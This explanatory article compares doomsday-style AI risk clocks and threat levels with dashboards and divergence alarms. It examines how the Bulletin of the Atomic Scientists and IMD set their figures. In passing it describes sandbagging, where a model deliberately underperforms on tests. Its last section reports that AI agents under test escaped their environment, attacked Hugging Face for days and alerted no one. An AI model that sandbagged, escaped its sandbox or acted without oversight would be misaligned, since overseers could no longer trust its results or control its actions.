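# Single-number AI risk indices as policy tools: doomsday clocks, threat levels and conflicting indicators

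## What is a single-number risk index, and what is the alternative?

A single-number AI risk index is a published figure that sums up the danger from artificial intelligence, such as a time on a clock face, a score out of a hundred or a coloured level. The organisations that publish these indices want to give people who will never read a technical evaluation some sense of the danger. The alternative, better known to financial analysts than to ministries, is to watch several measurements that normally rise and fall together and raise the alarm when they diverge. Either kind of warning may reach an official who has no training in machine learning and perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to make a phone call, change a plan or do nothing.

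### One news day, told twice

Such an official might learn that a developer has released a new AI model overnight and that outside testers have published their results.

In one version of the morning's press summary, the top item reads "AI risk clock moves two minutes closer to midnight". A panel of experts set the clock at 20 minutes to midnight in the autumn and has now moved it to 18. Lower down, the panel's chair mentions more capable models, slow regulation and military contracts. The item is invented, but it resembles a real announcement. IMD (2026), a business school in Lausanne, said in March that its AI Safety Clock had moved forward by two minutes, to 18 minutes before midnight.

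In the other version, the top item reads "Two measures of AI progress no longer agree". For three years, any model that did better on a standard set of exam questions also did better at long practical tasks, such as repairing a large program without help. The new model has the best exam result so far but is no better than its predecessor at the practical tasks.

The official learns from the clock story that a group of people who follow AI closely are more worried than they were in the autumn. That is useful to know, and short enough for her to pass on to a minister, who can repeat it in parliament. But if the minister asks what exactly has got worse, she can only list the three worries the chair named. Nobody can tell from the two-minute move how much each one contributed. She also can't check the figure, because 18 minutes from midnight isn't a measurement of anything she could look up.

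From the story about the two measures, she knows which tests to ask about and whom to call, but not whether to be more or less worried. The exam questions may have leaked into the model's training data, in which case progress is smaller than it looks. The practical test may have a ceiling that the best models have already reached, in which case progress is larger than the flat result suggests. The model may have underperformed on purpose in the practical test, which researchers call sandbagging, and that would be the most worrying explanation. Or the model may just be good at exams. Until somebody finds out which explanation is right, she has very little to put in a one-line note to the minister.

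### Indices, dashboards and alarms

A *headline index* is one public number, clock time, grade or level that summarizes the overall state of a risk. An *indicator* is a single measured series, such as a test score or a monthly count of incidents.

Some headline indices are *judgement-set indices*, meaning that a panel or an author decides the value without a formula. For the Doomsday Clock, a board of experts picks the time each year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) reports the time chosen that January.

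A *composite index* is a headline index calculated from several indicators by a stated rule. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) adds that the calculation should rest on an underlying model, an account of why these indicators belong together. To calculate the United Nations' Human Development Index, a typical composite index, statisticians convert life expectancy, schooling and income per head to a scale from 0 to 1, multiply the three results and take the cube root. The components have equal weight, and *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), a note from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), attributes this simply to the lack of a reason for any other weights.

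If an index takes the geometric mean of its components, a country that scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for schooling and 0.3 for income gets about the same overall score as one that scores 0.62 for all three. Anyone can redo this calculation, which nobody can do for a doomsday clock's time, but a reader who sees only the result can't tell the two countries apart.

A *threat level* is a headline index with a few ordered steps. The UK's terrorism scale has five, and on 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised the level from "substantial" to "severe", as the government announced in *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026). The United States once used a colour-coded scale for terrorism. The term describes the scale, not how the issuer chooses a step on it. British analysts weigh intelligence reports, but a government could also compute a level from a formula with cut-off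 points.

The alternative to a single number is a *dashboard*, which displays several indicators side by side without merging them. The chairs of an OECD expert group recommended a dashboard for judging how a country is doing, arguing that no single metric will ever be a good measure of a country's health. The handbook quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe on the dispute between aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a single summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts press coverage, and through it the attention of politicians. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, chiefly because they consider any weights used to combine the indicators arbitrary.

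That objection applies strongly to AI. As IPSP points out, people who assemble a dashboard without a theory of what they are ultimately trying to measure have no principled way to combine its indicators afterwards, so they fall back on weights set by convention or convenience. There is no agreed theory of how test scores, incident counts and safety rules add up to an amount of danger, so whoever merges them will choose the weights more or less by taste.

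A *divergence alarm* is a warning that somebody issues because indicators that normally move together have come apart. A gap between two indicators means little until one knows how they behaved in the past, and statisticians have a standard way to take the past into account. Suppose the quarterly changes in two test scores have had a correlation ρ of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. Express each new change in standard deviations from its own average, and call the two results x and y. The squared Mahalanobis distance, a common gauge of how unusual the pair is, is then

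$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

If both changes are one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1.1. With normally distributed changes, more than half of all quarters would be at least that unusual. If one change is one standard deviation above average and the other is one standard deviation below, d² is 10, and fewer than one quarter in a hundred should be that unusual, even though neither change is unusual on its own. If the two scores had never been correlated, d² would be 2 in both quarters, and there would be no divergence to report.

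The distance is also a single number, so an analyst could display it as prominently as a clock time, but it measures something different from a headline index. A value of 10 describes how two test scores relate to each other this quarter, not the amount of danger in the world.

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that two scores have diverged is falsifiable because anyone with the data can check it. The claim that they diverged because something dangerous is happening is falsifiable only if the issuer also says what people should expect to see next if it is true. People who run alarms can skip that step as easily as people who set clocks.

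### Three jobs of a warning

A warning can draw attention to a danger and give people a more accurate idea of how likely or how bad it is. It can also trigger an action that people agreed in advance to take at a given signal.

Everyday examples show that a tool can do one of these jobs while doing little for the others. A smoke alarm is very good at getting attention, but it makes the same noise for burnt toast and a burning kitchen, so it does little to help anyone judge how serious the fire is. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain informs a belief but leaves the reader to decide whether to take an umbrella. A circuit breaker cuts the power even in an empty house, where nobody notices or learns anything about the fault.

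When a person has to process a warning, its functions depend on one another. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organise the research on workplace warnings around a sequence of stages. The worker notices the warning, pays attention long enough to take in the information, understands it, forms beliefs and attitudes about it, becomes motivated to respond, and changes their behaviour. The process can stall at any stage. If everybody notices the time on a doomsday clock but nobody can say what it refers to, the process has stalled at comprehension, and more publicity will not help.

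Deciding on the action in advance partly avoids this problem. For example, a town council might decide to close the river road whenever the gauge reads four metres. The councillors can debate what that reading means months before a flood, with the engineer present, so the duty officer needs only the reading on the night. An AI warning could work the same way if a government had already decided which team responds to each signal, what that team does, and who can call off the response. Without that preparation, officials would still have to discuss what to do, even after a very informative warning.

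Changes that make an index better for one purpose can make it worse for another. A panel that published "between 12 and 25 minutes to midnight" would convey its uncertainty more honestly, but the range would make a much worse headline. If a government ties a threat level to expensive automatic measures, the people who set the level have a reason not to change it, so it becomes a poorer guide to what they believe.

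Issuers also differ in the jobs they claim for their indices. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the Bulletin intends its clock to warn the public and inspire action. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* aims to inform people and stimulate discussion rather than dictate policy, and disclaims any attempt to predict. Fairness requires considering these stated aims, but they do not settle whether an index suits an official's purpose, which its makers may never have intended. Each clock, score, threat level or alarm therefore needs a separate rating for each of the three jobs, and a high rating for attention is no evidence about the other two.

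### Policy legibility

*Policy legibility* is how readily an official who is not a specialist can tell what a signal means and what the issuer wants done about it. It comes down to four questions that the reader should be able to answer from the warning:

1. What did the issuer measure?
2. With what baseline is the issuer comparing it?
3. How sure is the issuer?
4. What should the reader do?

The British terrorism threat level is a useful example because it is fairly well defined. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a page on a police advice site, defines the levels by how likely a terrorist attack is, with "severe" meaning highly likely. The baseline is the level below, "substantial", which means an attack is likely. However, only the definition of the top level, "critical", mentions time (an attack is highly likely in the near future), so readers have to guess what period the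 other four cover.

The third question is easier to get wrong. "Highly likely" expresses the probability of an attack, not the analysts' confidence in that estimate, which they could hold firmly or on thin evidence. In the April announcement, the government gave reasons for the change, including a stabbing in Golders Green in north London and a longer rise in the threat from individuals and small groups. It called the process rigorous but did not state how confident the analysts were. It answered the fourth question clearly for the public, telling people to stay alert, report anything that does not feel right, and call 999 in an emergency. It did not give hospital managers or ministers the different answer they would need.

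The imagined clock story does worse on all four questions. The panel measured, at best, its own overall concern. The baseline is the previous setting, but no one has defined what a minute represents, so 20 is hardly more informative than 18. The story contains nothing about certainty and no instruction. A clock time can therefore be very easy to read and still have poor policy legibility. Issuers can fix some of this in the text they publish with the figure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for instance, published its 85 seconds with a list of steps for governments, including renewed talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their nuclear arsenals. The list gives officials an answer to the fourth question, but that answer would have been the same if the board had chosen 95 seconds.

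For the two measures of AI progress, by contrast, the testers can specify what they measured and how the scores moved together over the previous three years. They can also calculate how rarely a gap of this size should occur by chance, but that isn't enough to be sure, because a rare gap may still have a mundane cause such as a faulty test. The measures are weakest as a guide to what the official should do, because the next step is to find out why the gap appeared, and that is a job for a specialist.

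*Interpretive burden* is the knowledge, time and judgement that a reader needs before a signal can guide a decision. The *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises designers to avoid hiding vital information and to avoid overloading the reader. This is sound advice unless the vital information is itself what overloads the reader. An issuer who merges everything into one figure does some of the interpreting where the reader can't see it. That helps if the reader only needs to know that experts are worried. But if she has to decide whether to delay a government contract for the new model, she must still learn what the tests covered and why their results differ.

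## How is the Doomsday Clock set, and what does its time mean?

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known index set by judgement, and the makers of AI clocks borrowed the midnight metaphor from it. Its record of almost eighty years is long enough to show how a group arrives at such a figure and how much of the group's reasoning a reader can recover from the figure.

### A cover design and an editor

Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 as a newsletter. When it became a magazine in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed the cover. She first considered the symbol for uranium, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, an interview with Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president. Instead she drew the last quarter of a clock face, with the hand at seven minutes to midnight.

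Langsdorf said she chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked right on the page and "suited my eye", according to *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, an online history by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The time was not based on an estimate of danger.

The position of the clock's hand first had a meaning in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved it from seven minutes to midnight to three. He asked colleagues for their views and could draw on a wide network of scientists, but he made this decision and every later one himself until he died in 1973. In explaining the new time, the magazine told readers, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near", but added that they had reason to be deeply alarmed.

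The Bulletin was less careful in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and Rabinowitch had moved the hand to two minutes to midnight. It made what reads very much like a forecast, announcing that after a few more swings of the pendulum atomic explosions would "strike midnight for Western civilization".

He left the hand there for seven years, then moved it back to seven minutes to midnight in 1960. The reasons included the superpowers' restraint during the Suez crisis of 1956 and scientific cooperation that had begun in the late 1950s, so the cover reflected these improvements several years late.

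### Why the hand stayed still in October 1962

The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis, which historians often describe as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The Bulletin's timeline has no entry for 1962.

Part of the reason the clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis must be practical. The clock was a drawing on the cover of a monthly magazine. President Kennedy told the public about the missiles on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them on 28 October. Rabinowitch could hardly have printed and posted a new cover in those six days, and the emergency was over by the next issue.

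Rabinowitch did not move the hand closer to midnight after the Cuban missile crisis either. His next move, in 1963, was back to 12 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Bulletin's history calls the crisis a near-catastrophe and treats the treaty as a sign that the two governments knew they had to work together. This fits the rest of Rabinowitch's record. He moved the hand for new weapons, treaties and long wars, which change the danger for years, whereas the crisis ended within two weeks. If the clock measured how near war was on a given day, its settings would mean that October 1962 was safer than an ordinary month in 1958, when the hand stood at two minutes.

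The Bulletin no longer has to wait for a print issue to move the Clock, and Bronson told The Walrus that it reserves the right to do so at any point. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, however, the Bulletin left the time at 100 seconds. Bronson explained that the previous year's decision had already taken the rising tensions into account. Eleven months later, at the regular announcement, the board moved the Clock to 90 seconds, largely because of the war. In practice the Clock still runs on a yearly cycle, so officials can't use it to track changes in risk from week to week.

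### How the board decides

After Rabinowitch died, the Bulletin's board of directors took over setting the clock. A 2008 vote split the board into a Governing Board and a Science and Security Board, and the Science and Security Board has set the time ever since.

In April 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page listed 18 people. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, was chair, and Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, was executive chair. Most of the others worked on nuclear policy or climate, with a smaller group in biology and public health. None of the biographies mentioned artificial intelligence. The closest were those of Herb Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, and Robert Latiff, a retired general who writes about military technology. The membership has changed since then. The board has a duty to connect the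 Bulletin with outside experts, and with its 2024 membership it would have had to rely on them for much of its knowledge of AI.

Its members, who judge the danger, also advise the magazine's editors, speak to the press about the result and suggest new members.

The board normally meets twice a year, and its members follow their own fields in between. They begin discussing the next setting in the autumn. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2017* describes the move to two minutes to midnight in January 2018 as the outcome of a year of research and publishing, followed by "intense discussions" among the members. Before the board sets the time, it consults the Board of Sponsors, a separate group that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin then announces the result in January with a written statement.

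Members see plenty of data before they set the time. The texts that accompanied the 2026 setting contain figures for carbon dioxide, sea level and heat deaths. One of them, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), notes that the fate of more than 400 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium is unclear after the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. But Bronson described the setting as a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. She told The Walrus that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time, even though many board members do that sort of modelling in their own work.

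The board can use the answer to that question to decide which way to move the clock, but not how far. If every member agreed that 2025 was worse than 2024, they would still have to choose between, say, 88 and 80 seconds to midnight, and the Bulletin has published no rule for choosing. It also announces only the final time, without a vote count, a range or a minority opinion, so the public can't tell whether the board was unanimous or divided.

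In January 2015, when the board moved the hand from five minutes before midnight to three, the Bulletin launched an online Doomsday Dashboard. Its interactive charts showed some of the figures that the board considers, such as the size of nuclear arsenals and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Readers could check individual facts behind the setting but could not calculate it from the charts, because nobody had assigned the figures weights.

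The clock can move closer to midnight even as the number of nuclear weapons falls. In 1995, when the clock stood at 14 minutes to midnight, the world had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons. By 2015 it had roughly 16,000, but the clock stood at three minutes. The board's reasons included unchecked climate change and expensive programmes to modernise the remaining weapons.

### The readings since 1947

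The Bulletin gave these reasons for some of the main settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's cover design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
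| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change and misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on nuclear, climate, biological and technological risks |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | "Failure of leadership" on the same risks |

indy100's *What is the Doomsday Clock* (2026) counts 27 changes since 1947. Nineteen of them were towards midnight and eight away from it, and the last move away was in 2010.

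Langsdorf had drawn only the last 15 minutes before midnight, so when the directors chose 17 minutes in 1991, after a vigorous debate, the hand had to go outside the original picture. As the hand later approached midnight, whole minutes became too coarse. In 2020 the board moved it from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight and began to announce the time in seconds. The Journal's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* links the new unit to the rapid pace of world events. The Independent's *Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before* explains more simply that the hand was so close to midnight that the scientists had little choice.

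The size of a move is therefore hard to compare across decades. In 1995 the directors moved the hand forward by three minutes, more than twice the total time left to midnight in 2026. When the board moved it by one second in 2025, it said the public should take even that as a sign of extreme danger because the world was already so close to catastrophe. A second evidently stood for more in 2025 than in 1995, but the Bulletin has never published a way to convert between the two.

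The time has not changed since January 2026. The web page for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue still shows the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) says the next announcement is expected in January 2027.

### From nuclear war to climate, biology and AI

For most of its history, the clock was about nuclear war. The 1980 setting already came with a complaint about a drift towards disaster "in almost all realms of social activity", including crises over resources, but the board did not formally decide to count other threats to human existence until 2007. It named climate change and rapid developments in the life sciences and other new technologies. Biological threats later came in under the life sciences, and AI under other new technologies.

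The board moved the hand from seven minutes to five in the same year. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and many governments feared that Iran wanted one, so there was a case for moving the hand even under the old definition. The board's statement also called climate change a dire challenge to humanity. Nobody outside the board can tell how much of the two-minute change came from the world becoming more dangerous and how much came from counting more kinds of danger.

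The list has grown since. In 2018 the board wrote about the misuse of information technology, and in 2020 it called information warfare a threat multiplier, meaning that it weakens a society's ability to deal with nuclear war and climate change. Pandemics appeared in the 2021 statement. By 2026 the Bulletin was publishing separate background texts on nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies, the last mainly about AI.

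When the clock covered one danger, a single treaty could move it back five minutes, as in 1963. Now that it covers several, its time can hide progress on one of them. In 2015 the board acknowledged modest improvements in climate policy but still moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight. The board last moved the clock away from midnight in 2010, by one minute, after encouraging news on both nuclear talks and climate negotiations.

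### What the 2026 statement says about AI

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) devotes eight paragraphs to the previous year's dangers. Two are about nuclear weapons, two about climate, two about biology, one about AI and one about the rise of autocracies.

The board first mentions AI under biology, warning that it could help someone design new pathogens against which people have no effective defence. In the paragraph on AI, the board mentions the growing use of language models in critical processes despite their errors, and the spread of AI through the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China. It criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. It also expects AI to amplify disinformation, undermining the public debate needed to respond to the other dangers.

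The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer text, discusses military uses in more detail. The board considers AI for logistics and planning relatively benign and is more concerned about its use in command and control, above all for nuclear weapons. It cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that support the decision. The board replies that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if that person depends too heavily on a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

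Neither text discusses AI systems that escape human control, although The Independent put "out-of-control AI" in the summary at the top of its story. The board's case about AI is qualitative, with no test scores or counts of AI incidents, and mostly concerns what governments and armed forces are doing with the technology.

The board did not say how much of the four-second move was due to AI. The Bulletin's press release, reprinted in ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026), lists disruptive technologies like AI among the "major factors", along with nuclear weapons, biological security and climate change, but assigns no weights. The background texts are presented as explaining how each area contributed to the setting, but they describe the year's events in each area without attributing any number of seconds to it. The nuclear text mentions AI only in passing, as one of several things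 the great powers are racing to deploy.

The board would struggle to assign AI a share even if it wanted to, because most of these passages describe AI making another danger worse. The board could count a virus designed with AI as an AI threat or a biological one, and an AI adviser in a nuclear command centre as an AI threat or a nuclear one.

AI gets one paragraph in eight but appears in two of the four recommendations, so the text gives conflicting hints about how heavily the board weights it. The board wants countries to cooperate to reduce the chance that AI helps create biological threats. It also wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control. An official who works on AI can act on both requests, whatever the time on the clock.

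### What the Bulletin means by the time

The Bulletin's leaders have described the clock's purpose fairly consistently. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) reports that Alexandra Bell, who succeeded Bronson as president, said in January that the clock does not predict the future. Bell told Rogers (2026), in *Doomsday Clock 2026*, that it is "a tool for communicating" how close people are to destroying the world with their own technologies. In *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026), she calls it a metaphor for the amount of danger and a call to action. Some critics dismiss the clock as a stunt based on subjective assessments, according to *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (The Telegraph India), and Bronson concedes in her own account that the assessments are subjective.

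On Bell's description, the clock is a metaphor for danger, so to set it the board needs only a view about how dangerous things are now. The image of a clock makes it easy to confuse this with an amount of time. The UChicago News article that quotes Bell also describes the clock as showing how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe. Taken literally, that would require the board to have a view about when the catastrophe is due.

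The board does make claims about likelihood, though. In 2015 and again in 2016 it called the probability of global catastrophe "very high", and in 2026 it repeated that delay makes catastrophe more probable. These statements give no number or date, but they still claim more than a symbol does. It seems fairest to read the clock time as shorthand for a judgement that present conditions are more or less dangerous than before, and to look to the written statement for the board's more specific claims.

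Midnight has no fixed definition either. In 1953 it meant atomic explosions and the end of Western civilization. Rogers defines it as the moment when people will have made the Earth uninhabitable, a much higher threshold that a nuclear war between two countries might not reach. The 2026 statement uses the looser word "catastrophe".

The clock's time needs explaining even when it doesn't change. When the board kept it at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2024, it warned the public not to take this as a sign that the international situation had eased, and asked leaders to respond as if it were the most dangerous moment in modern history. A minister who saw only the unchanged figure would probably have drawn the opposite conclusion.

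## What do the AI clocks and scores measure?

The Doomsday Clock covers several dangers at once. In September 2024 IMD used the same format for AI alone. Other people and organisations sum up the subject in a percentage, a school grade or a capability score. These figures measure different things, though they can look like rival measurements of the same danger. Some are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

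### What midnight means on IMD's clock

IMD's AI Safety Clock is about *uncontrolled artificial general intelligence*, or UAGI. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. IMD counts such a system as uncontrolled only if it also carries out complex work without supervision in many settings and can act on the physical world.

IMD tracks three dimensions. *Sophistication* is how well AI can reason and solve problems, and *autonomy* is how far it can work without human input. *Execution* is its ability to affect the world outside the computer, for example through power grids, social networks, robots or weapons. In IMD's example, a sophisticated AI finds a weakness in the financial markets. If it is also autonomous, it could exploit the weakness without anyone knowing. But IMD considers the risk limited if even a highly sophisticated and autonomous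 AI cannot carry out its plans.

The definition of midnight has varied. At the clock's launch, IMD (2024) described midnight as the point when UAGI could inflict significant harm on humanity. A few weeks later, Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the clock, used a more severe threshold when he wrote in TIME of a tipping point at which UAGI could bring about existential risks. A year after the launch, IMD (2025) defined midnight as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. This last definition is odd because UAGI is uncontrolled by definition, so it can hardly become uncontrollable later.

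All three versions contain the word "could", so midnight on IMD's clock is the moment when a disaster becomes possible, whereas on the Doomsday Clock it is the disaster itself. IMD's 18 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds are therefore not comparable, although a newspaper reader who sees both will probably conclude that AI is the smaller worry.

The clocks' scales differ too. In December 2024 IMD (2024) mentioned that its clock runs from 11 p.m. to midnight. At 29 minutes to midnight the hand was just past the middle, and Wade told TIME's readers that "we are now about halfway there". At 18 minutes it has covered 70 per cent of the scale. Interpreting that percentage requires knowing what 11 p.m. stands for, which IMD does not explain in its announcements. The hand took most of a century to reach the middle if 11 p.m. stands for a world without computers, but less than two years if it stands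 for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

At the launch, Wade described the clock's opening position as a move from medium risk to high risk. The heading above the 18-minute reading on IMD's clock page is "A time for vigilance", which sounds milder than "high risk" even though the hand is 11 minutes closer to midnight than it was at the launch.

### Five readings

IMD has announced five readings, each closer to midnight than the one before:

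| Date | Time to midnight | Change | IMD's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 minutes | – | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents, little effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | 3 minutes | More capable agents, open-source models, competition in AI chips, ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | Cheap open-source models, autonomous agents, American and Chinese investment, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
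| September 2025 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | GPT-5 and other new models, agents in large companies, AI weapons, humanoid robots |
| March 2026 | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | Four flagship models in 25 days, agents in everyday software, military AI, diverging regulation in the US and Europe |

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own, such as booking a trip or fixing software. Agents appear in all five explanations. In December 2024 they were mostly plans and prototypes, such as OpenAI's forthcoming Operator and an error-prone feature that let Anthropic's Claude move a cursor and type. By March 2026 Microsoft had put agents in the Windows taskbar.

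IMD's March announcement gives the most detail on military uses. IMD reported that the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove all safety guardrails for military use and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. It also cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who placed leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises and found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. These reasons seem at least as alarming as those IMD gave in September 2025, such as GPT-5 and the opening of a humanoid robot shop in China, yet IMD moved the hand only half as far in March.

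Some of the material has little to do with losing control of AI, such as the March announcement's coverage of job cuts at the payments company Block and a UN report on how far automation threatens women's jobs. In September 2025, IMD's account of growing autonomy included products for keeping agents under control, among them a Salesforce command centre that it praised as the gold standard for trust and control. IMD may have listed the product as evidence that companies were using more agents, which would move the clock's hand closer to midnight, or as a safeguard, which would move it back.

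The two latest announcements also cite the same milestone. In September 2025 IMD wrote that agentic AI had crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment. In March 2026 it wrote the same and called this the most defining shift of the previous six months. Agents may have spread so much further over the winter that the second description was more accurate than the first, or the team may have moved the clock's hand twice for the same development. A published autonomy score for each date would show which.

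### How regulation moves the hand

IMD calls regulation central to its assessment but treats it as a counterweight rather than a fourth dimension. New models, chips and weapons push the hand towards midnight, and good rules can slow it or move it back. The team looks at national and international laws and at the safety policies AI companies write for themselves. It assesses voluntary guidelines differently from binding law because they may become law later, but it has not explained how many minutes this difference adds or removes.

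Wade's November 2024 article for IMD, *AI on the brink*, comes closest to showing the counterweight in operation. Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments put meaningful guardrails in place. He said that the veto of an AI safety bill in California had moved it closer to midnight and that the European Union's AI Act had helped push it back. The published readings show neither movement. The clock stood at 29 minutes to midnight both in September 2024 and in his article, and the EU had passed its Act before the clock existed. The most charitable interpretation is that Wade was describing factors the team had weighed against each other and used "moved" loosely.

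The March 2026 reading does not show how much each policy change moved the clock. The EU had begun to enforce the bans in its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and in December 2025 Finland became the first member state with full powers of enforcement. In the same months President Trump signed an order intended to override state AI laws. By Wade's rule, European enforcement should have moved the hand back and the American order should have moved it forward. The published move of two minutes combines these effects with that of new technology. The team might have moved the hand back half a minute or three minutes for European enforcement and still published the same total.

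### Could an outsider repeat the calculation?

IMD says its method combines data and judgement. The data come from a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and the team adds desk research. Experts then assess the material. IMD argues that several people with different expertise make better assessments than one person, particularly if each works independently, and that human judgement and data can make up for each other's weaknesses. It also admits that there are few, if any, true experts on the risk from AGI.

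There is a good argument for combining independent assessments, but readers can't tell how closely IMD follows it. Its clock page and announcements omit the number of assessors, their separate assessments and the spread between them. If five people had proposed 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 minutes in March, the average would have been 18, the same as if all five had proposed 18.

The dashboard does not solve the problem either. IMD gave the same counts of websites and feeds on its clock page in September 2026 as at the launch in 2024. These counts measure how much the team reads, not what it finds. News feeds are also a skewed source for measuring danger, because companies announce products often and prominently, while a laboratory may strengthen its security without announcing it.

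To reproduce the move from 20 to 18 minutes, an outsider would need a list of indicators, their values in September and March, a weight for each, and a rule for converting the total into minutes. IMD's clock page and the articles announcing its moves contain none of these. They also give no scores for the three dimensions, although IMD writes that it aspires to quantify them. Wade told TIME's readers that the clock is "based on hard data", which is true in the sense that most of the events he and his colleagues list happened and anyone can look them up. Although the clock uses news feeds, the step from events to minutes is a judgement, as it is for the Doomsday Clock.

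Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* made a harsher version of this complaint soon after the launch, arguing that the clock had no scientific backing. It also pointed out that Wade's post was funded by TONOMUS, a subsidiary of NEOM, the city Saudi Arabia is trying to build. The funding is a fair reason to ask for the method, but it isn't evidence that 29 minutes was too many or too few. Gizmodo's comparison with the Bulletin is more useful. It concedes that the Doomsday Clock may also be inscrutable on the surface, but credits the Bulletin with dozens of serious articles a year about the underlying risks. IMD's announcements are thinner, reporting many events but seldom explaining how a particular one makes people more likely to lose control of AI.

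### What two minutes says about each dimension

In its March announcement, IMD reported notable advances in all three dimensions, but readers can't tell how much each contributed to the two-minute change.

This matters because of IMD's own account of how the dimensions interact. If a clever and independent AI is fairly harmless until it can act on the world, then simply adding up the three dimensions would be a mistake, and multiplying them would be closer to the idea. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sophistication stands at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, autonomy at 0.8 and execution at 0.3. The product is

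$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$$

If sophistication rises by 0.1, the product becomes 0.24. If execution rises by 0.1, it becomes 0.288, an increase three times as large. A simple average would count both changes equally. A government that knew execution was the lowest-scoring factor might concentrate on keeping AI out of power stations, while one that knew autonomy had grown fastest might look at the rules for agents. The two-minute move gives no basis for choosing between these policies.

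In September 2025 IMD published a table that partly did this, with a column for each dimension and a short phrase for each reading. Within a year, for instance, the autonomy entries went from "early signs of agents" to deployment across whole companies. The phrases show the direction of change, and readers could check them against the news. But the table has no scores, and IMD did not sort the entries strictly by dimension. For February 2025 it put deregulation and the companies' retreat from safety under execution, which it otherwise defines as the ability of AI to act on the world.

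### The clock in July 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack lasted for days, and nobody knew about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Tang (2026) adds in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that hundreds of agents took part and none tried to notify a human.

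In March, four months earlier, IMD wrote that its clock's next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. These included fully autonomous agents operating continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and coordination between advanced models and other AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face fits the description of coordination well. It fits the description of autonomous agents only partly, because the agents acted across two companies without oversight but only for days.

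A copy of IMD's clock page from 5 September 2026, at least five weeks after the news broke, still showed 18 minutes, with the same explanation under the figure as in a copy from 29 April. An answer further down the page gave the time as 29 minutes and described OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, as recently introduced.

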